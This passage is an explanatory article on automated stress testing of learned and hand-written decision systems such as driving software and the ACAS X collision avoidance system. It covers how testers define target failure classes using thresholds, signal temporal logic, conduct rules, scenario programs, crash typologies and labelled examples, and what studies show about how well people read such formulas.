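# Specifying target failure classes for automated stress testing of learned systems

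## What does automated stress testing look for, and why give it a target?

Automated stress testing tests a decision-making system before people rely on it, to find out how it can fail. A search program runs the system in a simulator, or exchanges messages with it if it is a language model, and keeps changing the conditions until the system fails. Engineers have applied the method to collision avoidance for aircraft and ships and to driving software, and researchers have since extended it to language models.

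Learned systems are a large part of the reason for automated stress testing. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers can prove properties of a small neural network from its weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs. That leaves testers to treat the network as a black box, feeding it inputs and watching what it does. A search of this kind that finds no failure doesn't prove that the system is safe. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, a plain-language companion to the survey, lists as an open question how sure a tester can be of a system's safety after finding no failure.

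Someone also has to define failure for the search. The simplest definition is any bad outcome, such as any collision, and much of the early work used it. The alternative is to name a failure class in advance and search for that. A failure class is a particular subset of possible failures, such as collisions that the car could have prevented.

### The crosswalk example

A small experiment in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) has all the parts of an automated stress test. A car with noisy sensors drives at 25 miles per hour along an empty two-lane street towards a crosswalk. A pedestrian near the kerb walks towards the road at 1.4 metres per second.

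The system under test, whose failures the tester wants to find, is the car's driver, a hand-written rule with no learned parts. It is adapted from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues altered the formula so that the car treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, and therefore stops. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. They say outright that this is not a safe driver. They wanted to show that a search could bring out its bad behaviour.

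Disturbances are the parts of the environment that the search can vary. At every time step, the search picks six numbers: two for the pedestrian's acceleration (along and across the road), two for the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and two for the error in the measured velocity. A bell-shaped probability model centred on zero assigns a likelihood to each choice, so the pedestrian is more likely to keep walking straight than to swerve hard. The simulator moves the pedestrian, adds the errors to the car's measurements, passes the measurements through a smoothing filter to the driver, and moves the car. A run is one pass through the scene, up to a collision or a time limit. The failure set is all the runs that end in contact between the car and the pedestrian.

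In Corso and colleagues' notation, a sequence of disturbances x determines the run, f(x), when the system and its environment are held fixed. A requirement ψ divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. In the crosswalk example, ψ is "the car never touches a pedestrian". Testers can also write requirements in a formal language such as signal temporal logic. The probability model gives every sequence a likelihood p(x).

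### Three tasks

With these pieces a tester can set a search three different tasks.

Falsification searches for any failure, that is, any x for which f(x) violates ψ. A scenario in which a pedestrian suddenly leaps sideways into a car's bonnet would count.

Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the failing x with the highest p(x). A pedestrian who leaps therefore ranks below one who drifts a little off course while the sensors misread by a few centimetres, because the second case is more probable.

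Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system would fail if disturbances were drawn from the probability model rather than chosen by an adversary. This probability is P_fail = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}], the average of an indicator that equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise. The result is a single number covering the whole failure set.

The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give as one reason for finding the most likely failure that its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. That bound applies to each run separately, so many unlikely failures can still add up: ten thousand distinct failing runs, each with a probability of one in a million, have a total probability of one in a hundred. When disturbances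 vary continuously, the likelihood p(x) of a run x is a probability density, so its size depends on the units and the number of time steps. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily take such values as a sign of exceptionally low risk. They start from a failing run that a search has already found, draw many new runs from a distribution q centred on it, and weight each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for sampling where failures are common. This estimates the probability of a whole failure mode, meaning a group of similar failures, whereas the density describes only one point in it.

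Testers need to define failure for all three tasks, because ψ appears in each of them and a failure set full of irrelevant collisions spoils a probability estimate as much as a search. This would be true even if they always estimated the probability of failure, and there are two fair arguments for doing so. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues roughly that a method that maps the distribution of failures also finds failures along the way, and can then pick the likeliest. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification methods tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

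### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing (AST) addresses the second task, finding the likeliest failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the goal as an optimisation with a constraint:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T ∈ E

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, x_t is the disturbance at that step, T is the final step, and E is the set of states that count as failure. The product is the likelihood of the whole run, and the constraint requires the run to end in failure.

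Solving this problem directly is infeasible for most simulators, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length and the failing ones can be extremely rare. AST therefore treats the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice, in which an agent sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. In AST, the agent's actions are the disturbances, and the system under test is part of the world it acts on. Reinforcement learning, which improves an agent's choices by trial and error, then searches for the disturbances that earn the most reward over a run.

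The reward has three parts. Lee and colleagues give the general form, and the crosswalk experiment fills it in with numbers.

| Situation | General reward (Lee and colleagues) | Crosswalk (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Run reaches a failure | a constant R_E, zero or more | 0 |
| Run ends without failure | −d, where d is the miss distance | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian |
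| Any other step | log p(x \| s) | −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the disturbance lies from the average one |

The third row accounts for likelihood. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. The second row enforces the constraint, but only through a penalty. If the penalty were small, the agent would score better by letting the pedestrian cross unharmed and collecting the mild rewards of likely steps. The penalty is large enough to prevent this at the crosswalk, where the worst-scoring collision in the results totals −161, while a run without a collision is penalized by at least 10,000. The second row also includes the miss distance. Without it, all runs without a collision would receive the same penalty, and the agent would get no signal that a near miss was progress.

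Lee and colleagues do not distinguish degrees of failure. The first row is a constant, so a scrape earns the same as a fatal impact. Once the search has found a failure, it puts all further effort into finding a more likely one, even if the tester had a different kind of failure in mind.

The third crosswalk entry is a substitute for the log-likelihood, and it ranks runs differently. Suppose one run has ten steps with a deviation of M = 0.1 each, and another has a single step of M = 1 and nine of zero. Under the bell-shaped model, the run with ten small deviations is more likely, with a log penalty of 0.05 against 0.5. Under −log(1 + M), the penalties are 0.95 and 0.69, so the search ranks the run with the single large deviation higher. "Most likely" in this experiment therefore means most likely under a proxy that favours a few large disturbances over many small ones.

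The formulation does not depend on how the tested system was built. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer apply it to a neural network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. The disturbances are sideways pushes, and failure means the pole tips past a set angle or the cart moves too far. Users of AdaStress, a software package released under NASA's open-source licence, provide much the same things for any system: a simulation with random variables of known distribution, a failure criterion and, preferably, a measure of distance to failure.

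### Searching with nothing but random seeds

Lee and colleagues had to test a program whose internal state they could not read. They did this by choosing seeds for the simulator's pseudorandom number generator. A seed is the generator's starting number, and it determines which random events the simulator draws. At each step, the search picks a seed and the simulator turns it into a disturbance. The simulator returns only the likelihood of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The search cannot save a state and return to it, but it can reach the same state again by restarting the simulator and replaying the same seeds. The list of seeds so far can therefore represent the hidden state. Stanford AI Lab suggests that this arrangement may suit organisations that do not want to expose how their system works.

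The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are the seeds it has tried. Each iteration is one complete run. The algorithm begins at the root and follows the existing tree, choosing at each node the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the average reward that followed that seed in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried this seed there, and c sets the appetite for exploration. The second term is large for neglected seeds, so the search does not lock on to the first promising branch. On stepping outside the tree, the algorithm adds a new node and finishes the run with random seeds. It then uses the rewards it collected to update the averages along the path. Because the best run often owes its ending to that random tail, which the tree does not store, the algorithm keeps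 a separate record of the best sequence so far.

There are too many seeds to try them all, and an average over one visit is of little use. A rule called progressive widening therefore adds a new seed to a node only while the node has fewer than kN^α seeds, where N is the number of times the node has been visited. With the values Lee and colleagues used for aircraft (k = 0.5, α = 0.85), a root visited 2,000 times has about 320 branches, each visited about six times on average.

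Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so a search over seeds cannot improve a good disturbance by changing it slightly. The crosswalk experiment compared tree search directly with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances themselves. The network found better-scoring collisions in all three versions of the scene, with −62 against −131 in the first. Tree search could not reduce the sensor noise to zero, and the remaining noise added up over the run. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues also report that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. That is true of two versions, but their figures for the other are 800,000 steps against 1.85 million. The tree search figures are the average number of steps for one search multiplied by 100, to allow for the repetitions they thought necessary for confidence. Without that factor,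 a single tree search took fewer steps than the network in that version, at about 18,500. The network also had the advantage of seeing the pedestrian's relative position and speed.

Hidden state remains a practical problem. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, stress-test a ship's collision avoidance in a simulation built from compiled components, some of which may come from different suppliers who don't disclose their contents. They use a recurrent neural network, whose memory of past observations can partly compensate for state the search cannot observe. They start from the objective and general three-part reward of Lee and colleagues.

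### The ACAS X study

The best-known use of AST is on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing one, TCAS. ACAS X watches nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold. Its designers computed its logic in advance by optimising against a probabilistic model of encounters, rather than by training a neural network. Lee and colleagues belonged to the validation team and received prototypes as compiled programs. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

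The search varied what the pilots did when they were not following an advisory. Simulated pilots followed every advisory exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. Sensors were free of noise. For two aircraft, the team drew 100 starting positions from an existing statistical model, learned from radar records of US airspace, and ran 2,000 iterations of tree search on each. The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of the 100 starting positions. Ordinary random simulation found none with the same computing time on the same laptop.

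That 18% is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is, because the starting positions came from a distribution that favours conflicts and the search then tried hard to find a collision from each one. For a later prototype, plain simulation of almost six million encounters gave a near mid-air collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. The other 82 encounters aren't certain to be safe either, since the search may have missed a collision.

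The team sorted the failures by hand and found that most had more than one cause. Several resulted mainly from timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began the advised climb from underneath the other aircraft, and they met 36 seconds into the encounter. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, or turned and descended at unusual rates, or flew level and then accelerated vertically into the other aircraft's path just before passing it.

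When three aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre, 25 of 100 encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. In some, the middle aircraft had run out of room, and Lee and colleagues doubt that any satisfactory way out existed. Other encounters pointed to a design fault. ACAS X coordinates climbs and descents through messages between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others is supposed to stay level while they go around it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft received contradictory messages, followed the same vertical rate, and closed on one another without gaining vertical separation.

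Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who already knew of the coordination problem and, like the TCAS team, were working on it. The most actionable finding was therefore a rediscovery, but it is still good evidence for the method because the search found the fault without prior information that such a fault existed. The results also went into the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

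### Why "any collision" is too wide

The developers' list mixed a design fault with failures caused by pilots flying in ways almost no pilot does. The crosswalk example shows the same mixture more clearly. In the first version of the scene, the pedestrian starts two metres from the middle of the near lane, and in the most likely collision the pedestrian turns towards the oncoming car. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues blame the pedestrian for this collision and for the one in the version with two pedestrians, and say that neither result tells the designer what to change. In the remaining version, the pedestrian starts four metres out and keeps walking. The car does not react to the pedestrian until they are in the road, when it has little time to respond. The designer can address this failure by making the car look beyond the kerb. The driver, the reward and the definition of failure were the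 same in every version, so whether the search returned something useful depended on where the pedestrian started.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues attribute the problem to E, which they had defined as any collision. That definition includes a pedestrian walking into the side of a car that has already stopped. The miss distance probably makes the problem worse, because the search earns reward for bringing the pedestrian closer to the car in any way.

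Ranking failures by likelihood filters out only some of the irrelevant cases. Lee and colleagues point out that a failure is almost always reachable in driving, because an oncoming car can swerve into one's lane at the last moment, and that a probability model ranks such rare events lower. But p(x) describes only how the surroundings behave, not whether the system could have prevented the failure. An inattentive pedestrian bumping into a stationary car may well be more likely than any failure an engineer could fix.

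Some failures may not be worth fixing even when they can be fixed. ACAS X could intervene earlier to guard against a pilot who suddenly climbs into another aircraft's path, but it would then raise more alerts in ordinary encounters. Lee and colleagues leave that tradeoff to the designer.

Better search has not solved the problem. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that many methods for generating driving tests still aim only to make the car crash, and so produce crashes that no braking or steering could have prevented. It instead targets situations that are physically solvable but that the driving system still fails to handle. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled instant in the last two seconds before impact, the car had five metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. Of the methods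 it compared on a simulator's built-in autopilot, the best produced collisions that were avoidable about 60% of the time overall, with 39.8% in one set-up and 80.3% in another, where the car followed a different speed policy. The thresholds are the team's rough choices, and a car with no way to avoid a collision two seconds before impact may have had one four seconds before. Still, the avoidable share differed by a factor of two between the speed policies, which is a reason to target avoidable collisions explicitly.

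There is a reasonable case against giving the search a target. Lipkis and Agogino object to the common practice of biasing tests by hand towards the failures that experts expect, because the tester may then never discover unknown failures, which may be the most concerning ones in a safety-critical system. The three-aircraft fault turned up in a search for any near mid-air collision, and a narrower target might have excluded it. The strength of this objection depends on the target. "Collisions in which the pedestrian comes from behind a parked van" specifies the cause in advance, whereas "collisions the car could have prevented" excludes unavoidable collisions but leaves the causes open.

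Mathematically, adopting a target only means replacing E with a smaller set. The objective and the search algorithm stay the same. The work is in defining that set precisely enough that a program can decide whether the failure in each run belongs to it. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible, but found that this would require formal models of responsibility and blame in traffic, and left it for later.

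## In what readable forms can a designer state a failure class?

A designer can describe a failure by its outcome (how it ended), its conduct (what the tested system did) or its cause (what happened around the system to bring it about). In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a hand-written driver with no learned parts as it turned left across oncoming traffic. In one collision they found, the oncoming car switched on its turn signal but drove straight on. The tested car expected it to turn and pulled out in front of it. The outcome is the collision, the conduct is turning in front of a car that was too close, and the cause is the misleading signal.

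Each description picks out a different set of runs. "The cars collide" also covers a crash from the same study in which the oncoming car suddenly accelerated. "The tested car turns across a close oncoming car" covers harmless runs in which the other car did turn off. "The oncoming car signals and drives straight on" covers runs in which the tested car sensibly waited. A checking program also needs positions to check the outcome, the system's own actions to check the conduct, and the log of disturbances to check the cause.

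The crosswalk collisions showed that an outcome alone makes too wide a target. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America propose continuing the requirement "never crash" with an "unless". Naming the system's conduct is one way to supply the "unless", and it leaves the causes open for the search to find. Here is a class that combines an outcome with conduct:

*The car brakes at less than 2 m/s² for one second while the pedestrian is visible, and the gap between them falls below 0.5 metres within three seconds of the start of that second.*

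Corso and Kochenderfer set their driver's comfortable braking rate at 2 m/s², so a car in this class brakes less than it would for an ordinary stop.

### Ordinary language

Anyone can read that sentence, but most designers would start with a looser one, such as "the car barely brakes for a pedestrian it can see". Ye and Yin (2026) observe in *Feedback Makes Perfect* that written requirements routinely omit thresholds, leave triggers implicit and compress the timing, and that the people who write them would correct these gaps at once if they saw the consequences.

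The longer sentence specifies thresholds and timing, but it is still ambiguous. "Visible" could mean that nothing blocks the straight line between car and pedestrian, that the pedestrian is within range of the car's sensors, or that the car's perception software reports a pedestrian. Under the first meaning, the class includes cars that failed to react at night to someone their sensors could not have detected. Under the last, it excludes cars whose neural networks overlook someone standing in plain view, so the designer would miss some of the most serious failures.

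"Brakes" is ambiguous too. If it means measured deceleration, a car on ice with its brakes fully applied belongs to the class. If it means the controller's brake command, that car does not belong, and the class comes closer to describing conduct. The gap could be measured from the bumper to the pedestrian's body or to the centre point that represents the pedestrian in the simulator, and the difference matters when the gap is only half a metre.

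A conventional program cannot check the sentence until someone settles these points. Testers of language models often leave the description in words and have a judge model apply it.

### Thresholds

A threshold on one quantity is the simplest form that a program can check. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of miss distance, which is how close two aircraft or vehicles come to each other at their nearest point. For the pedestrian, the threshold would be gap < 0.5, which specifies the outcome in the failure class but not the conduct.

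Designers can join several thresholds in one rule. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, write rules for driving software in a small grammar of arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". The grammar has no operators for time, which is a problem for the braking class. The rule "gap < 0.5 and braking < 2" checks whether the car is braking weakly when the gap closes. A car that ignores the pedestrian for two seconds and then brakes as hard as it can is braking hard by then, so the rule misses the late reaction the designer wanted to find. The designer could instead compute a summary of each run, such as the longest spell of weak braking with the pedestrian in view, and put a threshold on that. This keeps the rule short but puts the difficult part of the definition in code that the rule's readers don't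 see.

Short rules can also look more sensible than they are. In a worked example by Gaaloul and colleagues, the safety requirement is that the car keeps to its lane, and a rule predicts a pass whenever the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away and the car is moving. A run at a distance of 4.2 contradicts the rule by failing, but a nearly identical run at 4.0 passes, so a language model lowers the threshold to 4.1. The new rule fits both runs, but it implies that a car keeps its lane better when it follows more closely, and the example gives no reason to believe that. Gaaloul and colleagues warn that such refinements can overfit the outcomes they were drawn from.

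### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time to such conditions. Nickovic set it out in a thesis on monitoring simulations of systems that mix analogue and digital electronics. STL formulas combine comparisons between a measured quantity and a number, such as speed < 120, using the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Three operators specify when the comparisons must hold. In Ye and Yin's definitions, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and a and b are times in seconds.

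| Written | Read as | True at time t when |
|---|---|---|
| G[a,b] φ, or □[a,b] φ | "always" | φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ, or ◇[a,b] φ | "eventually" | φ holds at one or more moments from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | "until" | ψ holds at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ holds at every moment from t to t′ |

G[0,20] (speed < 120), checked at the start of a run, means that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. With F in place of G, the speed would only have to be below 120 at some moment in that period. Ye and Yin report that a language model mistakenly made this substitution when it turned a requirement that a blind stay closed for five minutes into a formula that a blind closed for an instant would satisfy.

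The times count from the moment at which the operator is evaluated, which is not always the start of the run. Suppose that a parking planner must become active within two seconds whenever the car reaches a parking zone. The formula is

G[0,∞) (at_zone → F[0,2] planner_active)

The outer "always" applies the condition at every moment of the run, and the inner "eventually" allows the planner two seconds to become active, counted from each moment when the car is in the zone. Another translation in Ye and Yin's records was G[0,2] (at_zone → planner_active). It contains the right quantities and number, but it covers only the first two seconds of the run and requires the planner to be active immediately.

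Definitions of "until" differ on whether the left side must still hold at the moment the right side becomes true. A designer might write (gap > 0) U[0,10] (gap = 0) to mean that the gap stays open until contact, which comes within ten seconds. Ye and Yin's definition requires the left side to hold at the moment of contact, so the gap would have to be both zero and more than zero, and no run can satisfy the formula. Under definitions that require the left side to hold only before contact, the formula works as intended. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) uses such a definition, though its appendix also swaps the roles of the two sides, probably by mistake. Its experiment on how well people understand STL used only "always" and "eventually".

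With b for the car's deceleration, v for "the pedestrian is visible" and T for the end of the run, the braking class becomes:

F[0,T] ( G[0,1] (b < 2 ∧ v) ∧ F[0,3] (gap < 0.5) )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. G[0,1] (b < 2 ∧ v) means that braking stays weak and the pedestrian stays in view for one second. F[0,3] (gap < 0.5) means that the gap falls below 0.5 within three seconds. The "and" between them means that both time windows start at the same moment, and the outer "eventually" allows that moment to be anywhere in the run.

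Suppose that the pedestrian becomes visible at 4.0 seconds and stays visible, and that the car slows at 1.2 m/s² until 5.5 seconds and at 3 m/s² after that. If the gap first falls below 0.5 metres at 6.8 seconds, the run is in the class, with 4.0 as the starting moment. If the gap first falls below 0.5 metres at 7.2 seconds, the three seconds from 4.0 are over, but the run is still in the class because 4.4 also begins a full second of weak braking, and its three seconds last until 7.4. At 7.6 seconds the run is out, because the starting moment would have to be 4.6 or later, and the second after any such moment includes some firmer braking.

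Writing the class out like this also exposes mistakes in it. A stopped car has a deceleration of zero, so if a pedestrian in plain view walks up to its bonnet, the run satisfies every part of the formula. To exclude this blameless collision, as intended, the designer has to add a condition such as speed > 1 inside the "always". The formula also misses a car that brakes at 1.9 m/s² but touches 2 for an instant in every second, because the car never completes a full second of weak braking.

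The designer must also decide how to handle the end of the run, because many simulators stop at a collision, often before the three seconds are up. Letting the outer "eventually" reach only to T − 3 excludes every run in which the collision comes less than three seconds after the weak braking begins. It is better to let the outer operator cover the whole run and to count an "eventually" as satisfied as soon as its condition is met.

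Some versions of STL cannot express the class compactly. Corso and Kochenderfer's grammar leaves out "until" and does not allow nested time operators. A designer using it would need a separate clause for each possible starting moment, about fifty for a ten-second run in steps of 0.2 seconds.

The formula makes the timing exact but leaves "visible" as vague as it was in English. STL takes v as a given signal, true or false at each moment, and someone still has to write the code that computes it. A monitor can check any run against the formula and compute the run's robustness, a number for how far the run is from satisfying or violating the formula.

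### Rules of conduct

Engineers often have requirements for a system before they can describe its failures, and a failure class can be defined as the runs that violate a requirement. Flemström, Gustafsson and Kobetski (2018) describe an industrial format between prose and formula, called the guarded assertion. The guard specifies when the requirement applies, and the assertion specifies what the system must do. In their example, the guard is that a vehicle's electrical system is on and the vehicle is in reverse gear, and the assertion is that the rear lamp is enabled.

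The conduct half of the braking class makes a rule of the same shape:

- **Guard:** the pedestrian has been visible for one second.
- **Assertion:** at some point in that second, the car has braked at 2 m/s² or harder.

This is easier to read than the formula, and it makes the loophole more obvious, since "at some point" permits a tap on the brakes. But the rule doesn't specify an outcome, so a car that drives normally towards a pedestrian waiting 100 metres away breaks it. The designer can add a distance to the guard or count only the violations that end with the car close to the pedestrian.

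The checker for a guarded assertion watches the system without changing its state, so a rule whose guard never comes true produces no verdict. A tester can easily mistake this for a pass. Larger rule sets cover whole areas of driving. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and the Toyota slides express its rules in STL.

### Scenario programs

A scenario program describes a situation and leaves the system under test to respond to it. Scenic, a programming language for scenes in driving and robotics, is a well-known example. The designer places the objects, gives a range or probability distribution for whatever may vary, and adds conditions that every generated scene must meet. For the braking class, a program might put a parked van between 5 and 10 metres before a crosswalk, start the car at 10 to 12 metres per second, and have a pedestrian step out from behind the van when the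 car is 20 to 30 metres away. Each execution draws new values to produce a new run.

The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* says that scenario-based approaches describe failures at a high level, whereas sampling-based methods give the tester only individual examples. But scenario-based approaches mostly describe causes. The program above fixes where the pedestrian comes from but doesn't specify how hard the car brakes, so most of its runs may end safely. To target the braking class, a designer has to add the STL formula, or an equivalent check, separately. The program also limits the search to one cause, the parked van.

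The program does help define "visible" geometrically. Once the van, the car and the pedestrian have positions and sizes, a simulator can calculate whether the van blocks the car's view of the pedestrian. This calculation doesn't show what the car's perception software detected.

### Official lists

Designers can also take a class from an existing list. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts US crashes involving at least one light vehicle into 37 types, using records from 2004. Each type describes the vehicles' movements and the critical event just before the crash. The last type is "other", and the remaining 36 cover 99.4% of about 5.9 million police-reported crashes. A coarser update, *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019), has nine groups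 of types that account for 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported ones.

Crash types are the only form of statement that comes with figures on how much each class matters. Type 12, a pedestrian crash in which the vehicle made no prior manoeuvre such as turning or changing lanes, accounts for only 0.66% of the crashes in the 2007 report. But it accounts for 5.2% of the functional years lost, a measure of the harm from injuries and deaths, and ranks sixth of the 37 types on that measure. A designer choosing by frequency would pass over it in favour of the most common type, running into a stopped vehicle, which accounts for 16% of crashes.

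Type 12 is very wide as a failure class. It includes both crashes in which the car barely braked and crashes in which a pedestrian ran out too late for any driver to stop. It excludes near misses because the list comes from crash records, whereas the braking class begins at half a metre and so includes some. The types also mix outcomes, conduct and causes: "pedestrian crash" describes what the vehicle hit, "running red light" describes something a driver did, and "vehicle failure" describes a cause. "Running red light" also covers crashes in which the tested car ran the light and crashes in which another driver ran it and hit the tested car, although only the first kind is clearly a failure of the tested car.

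Najm and colleagues define each type by codes in the crash database, so a program can sort the records. Simulator logs don't contain these codes, so a tester has to translate each definition into data the logs do contain. The accompanying descriptions of typical crashes list factors specific to human driving, such as alcohol, drowsiness and young drivers, which may be of little use in identifying where software goes wrong.

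### Labelled examples

Finally, a designer can label some runs as inside the class and others as outside it, and have a program infer the rule. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, review methods for learning STL formulas from observed behaviour. The motivation they give is that formal specifications are often incomplete or missing.

Labels rarely determine a single class, though they are easy to give. Suppose that in every run marked "in", the car brakes weakly for a second and is also travelling faster than 10 metres per second. The labels alone don't show which of the two the designer objected to. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a case where the correct formula is known. It uses a hidden formula to label runs from a simulated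 communication network, then applies a standard learning method to recover that formula. The method returned a quite different formula, whose accuracy on further labelled runs was below the 80% target. The paper's proposed alternative returns a small set of formulas, at least one of which reached the target in that test, so someone still has to choose among them.

Better-chosen examples should help. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program learns a formula from a teacher who only labels runs and answers questions in ordinary language. The paper leaves a study with human teachers to future work.

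### How well do people read formulas?

Corso and Kochenderfer chose STL partly because its expressions are easy to convert into natural language. They list interpretability as one of three measures of their method's performance, but the evidence for it is their own reading of the formulas. The formula for the misleading turn signal is □[0,0] B, meaning that the other car switches its signal at time zero. A reader has to work out that B is the signal, which the paper's list of disturbances calls S. The formula also leaves out that the car then drives straight on, which is the simulator's default. In a formula for the crosswalk, the pedestrian's acceleration is always 0.019 in one direction and −0.026 in the other. This is easy to put into English, but the translation doesn't explain why the collision happens.

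Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested the general claim with 62 adults recruited from a university volunteer pool and from formal methods research groups. Participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. An STL formula restricted the routes blue could take. Participants had to judge whether every permitted route would win, whether some permitted route could lose, or whether no route satisfied the formula. A designer checking a failure class does much the same thing when looking for a run that the formula allows but the designer did not mean to include.

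Each participant judged 30 of 60 possible cases. The formulas were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and appeared in one of three formats: raw notation, indented English, or a decision tree. The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing randomly among the three answers would average 33%, but always answering "valid" would average about 50%, more than the participants did, because half the formulas were valid.

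Format made no significant difference. Participants preferred the English version but were not measurably better at judging it. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (rank correlation 0.28 with score), though the 13 participants who reported it were about as confident when wrong as when right. The most worrying result for safety work is that participants tended to approve formulas, usually judging valid ones correctly but misjudging those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking once they had found one winning route.

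These results don't contradict the narrow version of Corso and Kochenderfer's claim. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work by Greenman and others in which students and researchers did well at translating formulas of linear temporal logic, a related language, into English. People have trouble with the next step, working out which runs a formula allows. The English format is the best evidence for this, because people still had trouble even without the symbols. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that call formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

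The finding may not hold for engineers who write failure classes themselves, because most participants were new to formal methods, all were new to the game, and none had written the formulas. An engineer who has worked on one class for months should do better than a volunteer who sees it for a minute. The results apply more directly to a manager or regulator who has to approve a class that somebody else wrote.

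Hurley and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested whether drawing routes would help. Their 55 participants each judged ten longer formulas, with 43 to 97 symbols, as either "valid" or "invalid". Some had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". One of these groups had software that rejected any route the formula did not allow. Average accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The groups that drew routes scored 66% without the software and 67% with it, against 62% for a control group that drew nothing, and the differences were not significant. Drawing roughly doubled the time taken, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. When a formula was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it, so they understood the constraints but didn't find the losing route.

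That suggests having a machine search for such cases. Hurley and colleagues propose automatically generating varied runs that only just satisfy a formula and showing them to the person reading it. A stress tester already has the simulator and search program needed to do this. For the braking class, a single clip of a pedestrian walking up to a parked car would reveal the mistake faster than studying the formula would.

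Ye and Yin's software restates each formula in plain language, and the user accepts or corrects it. Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions (72%). Experts separately confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas as correct, but an automated judge had accepted those, so the audit does not show how often people approve a wrong restatement. Somebody should measure this, because Siu and colleagues found a tendency to approve.

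In the comparison below, only the rating for reading STL is supported by experiments with people. The other reading and writing ratings are judgements based on the cases above.

| Form | Precision | Ease of reading | Ease of writing | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one quantity | Exact, but blind to order and duration | High | High | Yes |
| STL formula | Exact about timing; signals such as "visible" need their own definitions | Easy to put into words, hard to see which runs it admits | Low | Yes |
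| Conduct rules | Good for conduct; outcome needs adding | High for one rule, lower for a large set | Medium | Yes, once each guard and assertion is formal |
| Scenario program | Exact about the situation; conduct needs adding | Medium | Medium, for a programmer | Yes for the situation; conduct needs a monitor |
| Official crash list | Low; blameless and preventable crashes share a type | High | Very high, since the list exists | Yes for coded crash records; simulator logs need a translation |
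| Ordinary language | Low unless the writer settles every term | Very high | Very high | Not by a conventional program; a judge model can score it |
| Labelled examples | Exact for the labelled runs, open for all others | High run by run, but no stated rule to read | High, though slow in quantity | Only after a program has learned a rule |

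## At which points can a search be held to the stated class?

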